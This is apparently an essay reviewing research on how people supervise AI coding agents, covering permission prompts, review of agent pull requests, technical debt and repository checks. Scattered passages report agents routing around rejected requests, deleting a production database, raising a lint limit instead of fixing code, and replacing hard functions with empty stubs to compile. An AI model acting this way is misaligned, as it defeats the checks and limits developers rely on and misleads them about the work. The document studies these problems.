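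Rejecting a request can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits they had tried to set. A user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may mean that it should leave that file alone, or that it shouldn't do anything requiring the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend that harnesses let users specify which they mean. Until they do, it would be safer to type the wider prohibition as an instruction than to rely on the reject button, though the agent may not always follow it.

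### Rules that settle nothing

If people answer permission prompts badly under pressure, they might do better by deciding in advance what to allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

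One group approved or rejected every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and asked the group about the rest, including all seven overreaching ones. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | Model screened actions | Wrote own rules |
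|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but the second difference was not statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

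The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

The 67% is slightly misleading, because people who wrote "never" did not see those prompts, leaving the more permissive participants to answer them. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even when the actions that rules blocked are included in the total, people approved 54% of the group's 245 overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything. Yan can't say why. Perhaps having written rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

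Approving an overreaching action wasn't always a mistake, either. Yan counts any action beyond the original request as overreach, but someone offered \$12 travel insurance may decide they want it. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which seems more like accepting a welcome suggestion than failing to supervise.

The participants also weren't developers, and nothing real was at stake. A development team can write much narrower rules than "deleting things", for example one that prohibits deleting branches on the server. Narrow rules should be easier to commit to, because broad ones can block actions the agent needs to take. The "never" rules in the study stopped 31 overreaching actions but also 11 necessary ones. A team that sets every rule to "ask" avoids blocking necessary actions automatically, but still relies on someone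 reading the prompts.

### What experienced users do differently

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a usage study that Anthropic published in February 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

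Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up earlier. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction under any strategy.

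Interrupting is a good way to correct an agent that is slowly going wrong. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interrupting is much less useful against sudden damage. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did it with one web request, too fast for anyone watching to react. Watching also gets harder as runs get longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes.

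The agent can also stop by itself. On complex tasks, Claude paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of those pauses it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. A user who turns on automatic approval may therefore still make many of the important decisions about the work.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read the transcripts and attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

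The model also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. It counted a session as a verified success if it judged the session successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that had run into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Experts also let the agent do more per prompt, about 12 actions compared with 5 for novices.

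This suggests that good direction depends more on what a person knows than on how often they intervene. The size of the gap is uncertain because the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcripts. For example, users were rated as more expert if they corrected Claude rather than being corrected by it, and a session that goes well may make the user look more knowledgeable. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value, which removes some other explanations but not this one. The study measures whether people got what they wanted, so it can't show whether experts are better at catching dangerous commands.

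### Would fewer, better-placed checks work?

If people tire of prompts but engage with plans, it seems natural to ask them less often and at more important moments. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. There is much less evidence that such checks catch more mistakes.

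Showing people fewer prompts did not help them catch overreaching actions in Yan's study. The model that screened actions cut the prompts from 18 to 10 per person without hiding any overreaching actions, but people approved slightly more of those actions, 46% instead of 40%. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so a larger cut in a long coding session could still help. But Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so preventing fatigue would probably not be enough.

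The best evidence on timing comes from Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*. They built a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the expected time a task takes. Its inputs are the chance that each step is correct and the time needed to check the work, find an error and redo steps. One of their tasks was an eight-step shopping job in which each step had an 87.5% chance of being right. The chance that $n$ steps in a row are all correct is

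$$0.875^n$$

The chance that the agent makes no mistakes is about 59% over four steps and 34% over all eight. Redoing a step takes 20 seconds. If the agent makes a mistake in step 1 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. A check after step 4 would cut that to four steps and 80 seconds. But if the mistake is in step 8, the agent redoes one step either way, and the earlier check wasted time. The model accounts for these possibilities at every step, so it places checks closer together where the agent is less reliable.

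Zhou and colleagues tested the checkpoints with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They cut it by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Even so, 39 of the 48 participants preferred checkpoints.

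The time saved is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that fewer checks are better, because the checkpoints gave people more checks than the alternative did. It also doesn't show that the checks were well placed, because no group had the same number of checks at other points. Evenly spaced checks might have saved just as much time. The experiment also measured time spent on mistakes that the agent could fix by redoing the work. If a command permanently destroys something, a check after it runs is too late, however well the model spaces the checks.

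In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) try to place checks where each developer wants them. Of the 21 experienced engineers they surveyed, 11 preferred to hear from the agent at key milestones. Their coding agent, Hedwig, records which actions a developer approves, rejects or corrects. It uses this history to estimate whether a new action needs a check, based on features such as the size of the change and earlier rejections of similar actions. A developer can also set fixed prohibitions, which the harness enforces regardless of the history.

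They compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks containing 11 edits. Hedwig learned from an invented history of decisions, either by a cautious developer or by a permissive one, while Claude Code received the same preferences as written rules in CLAUDE.md. Another model judged which edits needed a check:

| Developer | Checks needed | Hedwig | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6 checks, including all 4 needed | 2 checks, both needed |
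| Permissive | 0 | 4 checks | No checks |

For the cautious developer, Claude Code failed to raise two edits that its rules explicitly required it to raise. Hedwig raised both, but it also interrupted the permissive developer four times unnecessarily. Each setup was run only once, so these numbers are little more than an illustration. They also leave out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, which would have appeared before every edit. Because no people took part, the test can't show whether a developer would review an edit more carefully when Hedwig raised it.

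Learning from approvals has another problem. Salerno and colleagues point out that, in adaptive permission systems generally, repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a considered preference. If a tired developer approves thirty commands without reading them, a system that treats each approval as a sign of trust will ask less often just when the developer has stopped paying attention. Shukla and colleagues partly anticipate this by also recording how carefully the developer reviews changes, but they haven't tested whether Hedwig can distinguish trust from fatigue.

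## What happens when people review the finished code?

An agent's work usually reaches other people as a pull request. Suppose the agent that repaired the date parser opens one in the library's shared repository. This is the usual path from there:

| Stage | What happens | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | A server builds the library and runs its tests and style rules | A crash on "31/12/2026", or a badly formatted line | Anything no test or rule covers, such as the American customers |
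| Comments | People or review programs read the changed lines and ask about them | Broken American dates, if a commenter remembers those customers | Facts the commenter doesn't know, and effects on code outside the changed lines |
| Requested changes | A reviewer withholds approval until the author revises the code | A revision that doesn't answer the objection | New faults that the agent adds elsewhere while revising |
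| Merging | A person or program adds the code to the main version | A conflict with someone else's edits to the same lines | Whether anybody has read the code |

Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after each revision they request, they have to reread everything, because the agent may have changed something unrelated.

In a collection of 33,596 agent pull requests from public GitHub projects, only 39.7% received a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and some of those accounts were bots.

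### How much depends on the repository

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, used this collection to measure how much what happens to a pull request depends on the project that receives it. The data cover five agents, including Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, from December 2024 to July 2025. The main outcome is resolution time, the time between opening a pull request and merging or closing it.

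Russo explains the measure with two imaginary repositories. One resolves three pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and the other after 20, 40 and 80. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, the waits are equally spread out within each repository, since the longest is four times the shortest in both. But the typical wait is twenty times longer in the second repository, so most of the variation lies between the two. The intraclass correlation expresses this as a share:

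$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance between repositories and $\sigma^2$ is the variance among pull requests within one repository. For these six waits, a simple calculation puts the between-repository share of the variance at about 88%. If the longest wait in each repository were fifty times the shortest, with the same typical waits, the share would fall to about 47%, even though the difference between the two repositories would be unchanged. Comparing agents with people therefore requires $\tau^2$ itself as well as the share.

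For real agent pull requests in 392 repositories, the share is 39% after allowing for the size and type of the change, the agent, and features of the repository such as its popularity and age. The estimate is fairly rough, with a 95% interval from 24% to 52%, and leaving out one particular repository lowers it to 31%.

Russo then compared agents with people in 280 repositories that had enough pull requests from both. The variance between repositories was 1.09 for agents and 0.62 for people, a ratio of 1.76 (95% interval 1.41 to 2.18). Where waits run to several hours, an agent's pull request in a repository one standard deviation slower than average typically takes about 2.8 times as long as in an average repository, and a person's takes about 2.2 times as long.

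The study can't establish what causes the difference. Some projects may have unwritten rules for agents, and only 7 of 316 had a written one. The choice of agent could also matter, because 285 of the 392 repositories received pull requests from only one of the five agents. Pull request size shows a similar pattern, so part of the difference may exist before anyone reviews the code. The agent data also end in July 2025, before the release of most of the models discussed here. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust rankings that pool merge rates across projects, since an agent can rank well because of the projects people use it on.

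### Merged within six minutes

Of the agent pull requests that were merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. In the repositories Russo used to compare agents with people, 9.6% of agent pull requests were merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones.

A fast merge doesn't prove that nobody looked at the code, although two minutes is too short to review a substantial change. A developer may read the patch on their own machine, then open the pull request and merge it straight away, and GitHub would not record that they had read it. Project owners and members launched 43.8% of the agent pull requests but wrote only 27.8% of the human ones. Some of the fast merges are therefore probably maintainers accepting work they had already checked, but the records can't show how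 many.

### Patches that pass the tests

Maintainers often reject patches that pass their tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this on SWE-bench Verified in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a model or a person had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests.

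The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing patches, even after an adjustment for inconsistent judgement. For this adjustment, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50% (34 divided by 68). After the adjustment, the models' test pass rates were on average 24 points higher than their acceptance rates.

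The 68% means that maintainers refused about a third of the code their own projects had once accepted, perhaps because standards have changed or reviewers disagree. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a patch is bad.

Maintainers rejected some patches for style, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because they found that the patches broke something else or didn't solve the problem, so the tests had missed faults in behaviour too.

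Agents in real use might do better. The models had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so maintainers could reject a much smaller share of current models' code. However, the maintainers had instructions to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require.

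Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a newer benchmark that builds maintainers' judgements into its grading. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain and defined what they would merge. The criteria include the quality of the agent's tests, the style of its code and whether it stayed within the scope of the task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a submission that fails any "blocker" criterion scores zero.

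Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.4% on the main set of FrontierCode 1.1, according to CodeSOTA's *Agent evaluation*. The same model passed more than 93% of the easier SWE-bench Verified tasks in Liu and Han's study, but FrontierCode also uses different tasks, so stricter judging may not explain the whole gap. The 54.4% is also an average rubric score, not the share of patches a maintainer would merge. Nobody seems to have repeated METR's blind review with models from the second half of 2026.

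The tests an agent adds to its own pull request can also mislead a reviewer. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the promised gain when the researchers measured them, while 9 had no significant effect or made the code slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old, slow code. That is normal for tests that check whether a program still gives the right answers, but it means that passing them was not evidence that the code had become faster.

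### Maintenance after the merge

Reviewers can accept code that contains technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save effort now but make later changes harder.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Later commits changed or removed lines written by agents about as often as lines written by people. But they corrected agents' lines, mostly to fix bugs, at a 49% higher rate (95% interval 5% to 112%). The absolute difference is modest. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

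In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from the same collection that Russo used. Within 90 days of merging, projects had reverted 6.1% of pull requests by Codex, 11.5% of those by people and 14.5% of those by Devin, Cognition's agent. The revert rates for the other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from the rate for people. Kraishan writes that the "feared debt has not materialized", at least on these measures and within this period.

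The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Xia and Miller found no significant difference in reverts either, and a project can fix a bug without reverting the change that introduced it. Kraishan's comparison of agents is less convincing, because it pools repositories that mostly used a single agent. Codex may have a low revert rate partly because of the projects and tasks people used it for.

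Counts of flaws are harder to interpret. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran code-checking programs on 302,600 commits by AI assistants. They found 484,366 new problems, 22.7% of which remained in the latest version of the project. Nearly 90% were code smells, which are signs of poor structure that may never cause a failure. The count covers only AI-written commits, so it doesn't show whether people would have left fewer problems.

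None of these studies could assign the same change to both an agent and a person. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that comparison, using 100 sequences of three changes from Python projects. Agents made each later change twice, once starting from the developers' earlier code and once from their own. Across five coding systems and two models, agents succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code.

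Agents did worse on their own code than on the developers' code entirely because of earlier failures. In 68% of cases, the agent's code already failed hidden tests for a previous change, and agents almost never repaired it. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, agents did about as well on it as on the developers' code. Cuadron and Gupta found a similar pattern in their longer chains of requests.

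This suggests checking for broken behaviour before untidy code when review time is limited, at least if another agent will do the next job. A person might have more trouble with untidy code than an agent would, and three small changes are too few for poor structure to build up. The experiment also had no reviewer. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change at the previous step, which any reviewer would have noticed.

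Evidence over longer periods may come from Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*. They plan to have agents redo fixes that developers made before 2021 and compare how debt grows from one release to the next. So far they have published only the design.

### More code than people can read

An agent can write a pull request in minutes from a one-line prompt, but reviewing it takes about as long as it ever did. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the open-source database query engine Apache DataFusion, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) that the project's open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Much of the AI-generated code Lamb sees is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom rather than the cause, and automated checks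 are unlikely to catch either mistake.

Lamb used to give every newcomer a careful review because opening a pull request took effort and was a sign of commitment, which it no longer is. In an earlier post, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb describes getting what looked like unedited AI replies to review comments within minutes. Neither side learns much from such an exchange, and Lamb could have asked an agent directly.

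*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey which found that low-quality AI contributions affect the largest projects most, and that maintainers of those projects rank burnout as their top concern. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that projects rarely merged pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop, and typically closed them within three days. Most were closed without a reason. The reasons maintainers did give ranged from a failed build to "looks AI to me", so the flagged set may include some decent work that only looked suspicious.

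*What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) gives a more positive account. De Icaza estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs. The fixes were mostly wrong a year or so earlier, but now they are mostly in the right area. SwiftTerm may simply attract people who use it and want their own problem fixed, whereas DataFusion also gets contributors who submit to dozens of projects a month.

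Review work can also increase for a company's own staff. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a study of one company where AI tools roughly doubled the number of pull requests per engineer. Automated review overtook human review there, and the load on each remaining human reviewer also roughly doubled.

Besides the volume of code, developers find code harder to judge when they haven't written it. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues spent "quite a bit of time" working out where to make a tiny change, such as a font size, in code an agent had written. Another shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before, after reading every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit".

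Several developers in the interviews read the test results instead of the code. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the source code as a black box. This would work if the tests captured everything the software has to do, but they can fall far short of that. The leap-year function, for example, passes its three visible tests by listing their answers. The risk is greater when the same agent wrote both the code and the tests.

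Reviewers who skim a change also miss a chance to learn how the system works, which would help them review later changes. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* describes Storey's distinction between debt in the code, "cognitive debt" in a team's shared understanding and "intent debt" in its record of reasons. If everyone who remembers the American customers leaves the date library's team, nobody will know to object when an agent swaps the numbers in the American parser. This worry is plausible, but the studies here measure reverts, bug fixes and waiting times, not how well a team understands its own code.

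### Automated reviewers, smaller changes and risk

One response is to automate some of the reviewing. Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied what happened after GitHub introduced its Copilot reviewer in 2025. Projects handled people's pull requests faster with the reviewer but took longer to review and merge those from bots. They also received more pull requests, and maintainers' workload rose. The increase in contributions from bots lasted, but contributions from people declined over time.

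Tunc concludes that the reviewer made the burden worse by encouraging more submissions. That may be right, but agents were spreading quickly in the same period, and projects with growing queues had the most reason to enable the reviewer. The study measures speed and workload, so it can't show whether the reviewer finds faults that people would miss. An automated reviewer is probably most useful for mistakes that are visible in the code itself. Like the coding agent, it has no access to an agreement that exists only in a chat channel.

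Smaller changes should be easier to review, and projects seem to prefer them. In *Merged, Not Measured*, projects accepted smaller fixes that removed code more often than large additions. In Kraishan's data, Claude Code's pull requests were by far the largest, with a median of 495 changed lines. They waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with 1 to 4 hours for the other agents. Both findings are correlations. Small changes may go through quickly because they solve easier problems, and an accepted change isn't necessarily correct. If a large feature is split into ten pull requests, the reviewer still has the same amount of code to read and must also check that the parts fit together.

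A team that can't review every change carefully has to decide where to spend its time. Lamb now tries to match the effort of a review to the effort the author seems to have made, and DataFusion limits how many pull requests one person can have open. Both practices protect maintainers' time, but an author's effort is a poor guide to how much damage a change could do. For example, a careless-looking patch to a login page may need closer review than a painstaking one to the documentation.

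Matching review to risk makes more sense. In the date library, a spelling fix in a comment could go in after the automated checks, while any change to how the library reads dates would need approval from someone who knows its customers. The team would have to decide which changes need approval by the files or functions affected rather than the number of lines changed, because a one-line change can swap day and month.

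There is little direct evidence for this approach. The closest is Xia and Miller's finding that in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review, later commits changed or removed agents' lines more often relative to people's. A 10-point rise in the unreviewed share was associated with a rise of about 6% in that ratio. The result is barely statistically significant, and teams that skip review may be careless in other ways. It also concerns how many pull requests were reviewed, not which ones. Russo says that rules routing agents' pull requests through review, and limits on how fast agents can submit them, need to be tested in an experiment before anyone recommends them.

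## How do practitioners prepare a repository and harness for agents?

Reviewers have more time for risky changes if the agent has already corrected its routine mistakes. Many teams try to arrange this by writing down their rules, adding automatic checks and reorganising the repository. Böckeler divides this work into guides and sensors. A guide directs the agent before it acts. A sensor reports on what the agent has produced, so that the agent can correct it before a person looks. Either can be a deterministic program, which gives the same answer every time, or depend on a model's judgement:

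| | Deterministic program | Model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | A script that makes a routine change across all the code | An instruction file, which the model has to interpret |
| Sensor | Tests, type checkers, lint checks | A reviewing agent |

According to *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, teams need both guides to keep the agent from repeating the same mistakes and sensors to find out whether the rules in those guides worked.

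### One rule in three forms

Suppose a web shop keeps its pages in `ui/`, its business rules in `services/` and its database code in `db/`. The team doesn't allow code in `ui/` to query the database directly. The function in `services/` that fetches orders also checks whose orders they are, so a page that runs its own query could show one customer another customer's orders.

The quickest way to give an agent this rule is to add a line to AGENTS.md: "Code in `ui/` must get its data through `services/`, never from `db/`." The line is about 30 tokens long and is sent with every step, so it adds 2,400 input tokens to a long task of 80 steps, most of them at the discounted price for repeated text. But agents don't reliably follow such lines in everyday projects. If the agent breaks this one, the page still works and nothing reports the mistake.

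The team could instead write a lint check, a program that inspects source code without running it. This one fails whenever a file in `ui/` imports anything from `db/`, and the error message explains the repair:

```text
ERROR ui-no-database: ui/orders.py imports db.connection
Pages must get data through services/, which checks permissions.
Use orders_for(customer) in services/orders.py, or add a function there.
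```

The check takes about a second, uses no tokens until it fails, and catches every forbidden import but nothing else. If the agent puts the query in a helper function in a new `shared/` folder and the page imports the helper, the check passes.

In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), Böckeler describes trying something very similar on an analytics dashboard that she rebuilt with agents. Her rules specified which folders could import from which. The agent broke them a handful of times, then corrected itself using the error messages. She also required every new file to go in the existing folder structure, to stop the agent from creating folders that the rules didn't cover.

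The wording of the message may matter too. For most warnings, Böckeler had written advice on what to do, but she later discovered that she had written none for the warning about overly complex functions. The agent often responded to that warning by just raising the permitted limit. The missing advice may explain this, but complex functions may also be harder to fix.

A reviewing agent is another model that receives the finished change and the rule, usually without the conversation that led to the change. It might notice the query in the shared helper, because it can consider what the code does as well as what it imports. On the dashboard, an AI review found authentication code in a component that was only supposed to connect the other parts, which no import rule would have caught. But when Böckeler repeated the review, it found a problem the first run had missed.

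| | Instruction | Lint check | Reviewing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page imports `db/` | Agent may still do it | Always caught | Usually caught |
| Query in a shared helper | Agent may still do it | Missed | Sometimes caught |
| Consistency between runs | Varies | Identical | Varies |
| Cost | A few tokens at every step | Some work to write, then almost nothing | Thousands of tokens for every review |

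For a rule this clear, the lint check is the best choice and makes the instruction largely redundant. *Fragments* (2026) draws the same lesson from a discussion between Böckeler and Chris Ford. Models handle vague rules well, but a deterministic check gives more assurance when a rule is objective. A reviewing agent is more useful for questions such as whether code belongs where it is. Böckeler runs this kind of review about once a week rather than on every change.

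### What an added check changes

A test that accompanies Sensez, a code-checking tool, compared giving an agent written principles alone with giving it the same principles plus a mandatory check. With the check, the agent introduced 2 new quality problems instead of 14 and used 8.7% more tokens, or roughly 9,000 extra tokens for each problem avoided. *CodeHealth as a Prerequisite and Compass for Coding Agents* reports a similar effect for a commercial measure of code quality. With CodeHealth guidance, Claude removed all signs of poor structure from 52% of files, compared with 5.7% without it.

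Both results come from people promoting the tool or measure, and an agent given a score to improve will naturally do better on it. The results show that agents respond to checks, but not that the resulting code is easier to change. Trivedi and Schmitt's comparison of clean and messy repositories is a reason for caution, because the success rate hardly differed between them.

Checks can also work against each other. Limits on file and function length led Böckeler's agent to split the dashboard's interface into ever smaller components, which then had to pass eight or ten values to one another. For some warnings, she lets the agent make an exception if it records a reason, and she starts her review with those exceptions.

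No combination of checks reliably catches a misdiagnosed bug, an unnecessary feature or a misunderstood request. For example, the web shop's import rule would pass a page that shows the right customer the wrong total.

### A million lines without manual code

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI used every kind of guide and sensor to build an internal product in which Codex wrote everything, including the tests and documentation. Three engineers began the work in late August 2025, and the team later grew to seven. After five months, the repository contained about a million lines, and the team and its agents had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests.

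The pull requests averaged about 670 lines each. At the reported rate of 3.5 per engineer per day, each engineer was responsible for more than 2,300 new lines a day, far too many to read closely. Lopopolo therefore doesn't require human review. Codex reviews its own change, requests reviews from other agents and revises the change until they approve it.

Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames on the environment rather than on Codex. When Codex failed at something, the engineers asked what tool, rule or information was missing and had Codex add it to the repository.

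One team began with a single large AGENTS.md, but it took up context the agent needed for the task and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents for a folder of design documents, plans and product specifications. Automatic checks verify the links between the documents, and an agent regularly looks for outdated ones and proposes corrections.

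Each area of the product has the same layers, from data types to the user interface, and lint checks enforce which layers may depend on which. As in the web shop, the checks' error messages include repair instructions. Lopopolo says that a team would usually postpone such a strict architecture until it had hundreds of engineers. Codex wrote the checks, so adding them took little effort.

The team also gave Codex access to the running product. Codex can start a separate copy for each change, operate it through a browser and search its logs and performance measurements. It can therefore check for itself whether it has met a request such as "make startup take less than 800 milliseconds".

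Poor patterns still spread. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote their preferences down as rules and scheduled Codex tasks to look for violations and propose small repairs. People can review most of these repairs in under a minute.

Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product, so a small team can build working software this way. But the case doesn't establish that the preparation was responsible, because nobody built the same product without the strict layers or the scheduled cleanup, and the models improved during those five months. Lopopolo's estimate that the work took a tenth of the usual time also lacks a comparison. OpenAI sells Codex, and companies are less likely to publish failed experiments. Lopopolo warns against expecting the same results without a similar investment, and says that nobody knows how such a codebase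 will hold up over years.

In her first memo on the article, Böckeler pointed out that the measures mostly protect the internal quality of the code. She wanted an explanation of how the team verified that the product did what it should. Her criticism is slightly too harsh, because Codex reproduces reported bugs in the running product and records a video of the repaired behaviour. But Codex performs those checks itself, and Lopopolo gives no figures for how many faults they miss.

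### When one agent writes the code and the tests

Böckeler's concern applies to any team that lets an agent write its own tests. Slides from Thoughtworks (2026) describe agents that write tests to match code they have already written, then change both together. Tests changed this way can't show that the code has stopped doing what people wanted.

Böckeler let agents write all the dashboard's tests so she could examine them afterwards. One file had 100% statement coverage, meaning the tests ran every statement in it. She used mutation testing, in which a program makes small deliberate errors in the code and checks whether any test fails. The tests missed 13 of these errors in that file. A large test of the whole application had run the code without checking what it produced.

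Mutation testing can expose weak tests, but not tests that require the wrong behaviour. Finding those requires someone who knows how the code should behave.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Sometimes an existing program already defines the right behaviour. Bun, which Claude Code runs on, executes JavaScript outside a browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun, used an early version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is another case of a company describing its own product.

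Sumner wanted to port Bun from Zig to Rust because it kept crashing and leaking memory. Zig programmers must remember to release memory themselves, and a style guide could have included that rule but not enforced it. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. In Böckeler's terms, the port relied on a deterministic sensor, the compiler, instead of a guide.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude recorded the result in a porting guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 instances of Claude worked in parallel on all 1,448 files. One instance translated a file, two others looked for errors in the translation, and another applied the corrections. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Sumner merged the port once the whole test suite had passed on all six platforms.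 The model usage would have cost about \$165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

The existing program and tests made this work unusually easy to check. A reviewing agent could compare each Rust file with the Zig original. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on either version. On Linux, there were 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million individual checks, and Sumner reports that none of the tests were skipped or deleted. Nobody had to decide what Bun should do, which is often the hardest part of building something new.

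Even a very large test suite can miss faults in situations that nobody thought to test. The port still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, the agents had translated a Zig assertion into a Rust form that the compiler removes from release builds. The assertion contained a call that the development server needed, so the affected feature worked in debug builds but broke in the release builds that users run. In another, a placeholder value cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

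Sumner mostly responded to mistakes by changing the process that produced them. When Claude made the code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify workarounds, Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours. Some tests used so much memory or disk space that Sumner had to impose limits through the operating system instead of relying on instructions, and the machine still crashed several times.

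Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year for the rewrite. That may be low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month rewrite can take two years because the original program keeps changing. But Sumner says the realistic alternative was no rewrite. The Rust version is in wide use. Claude Code has run on it since June 2026, and Willison found traces of it in an installed copy.

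A team without an existing program can still write down expected results in a form that people can check. Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, introduces an article by Matteo Vaccari on treating tests as data for this reason. In the date library, such a test could be a table:

| Parser | Input | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Day-first | 03/04/2026 | 3 April 2026 |
| American | 03/04/2026 | 4 March 2026 |

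Someone who knows the customers can check these rows without reading any code, and an agent that swapped the numbers in both parsers would fail the second row. Böckeler says in SE Radio's *Birgitta Boeckeler on Harness Engineering for AI Agents* (2026) that this works well for services that receive a request and return a reply, but is harder to use elsewhere.

### What people actually build

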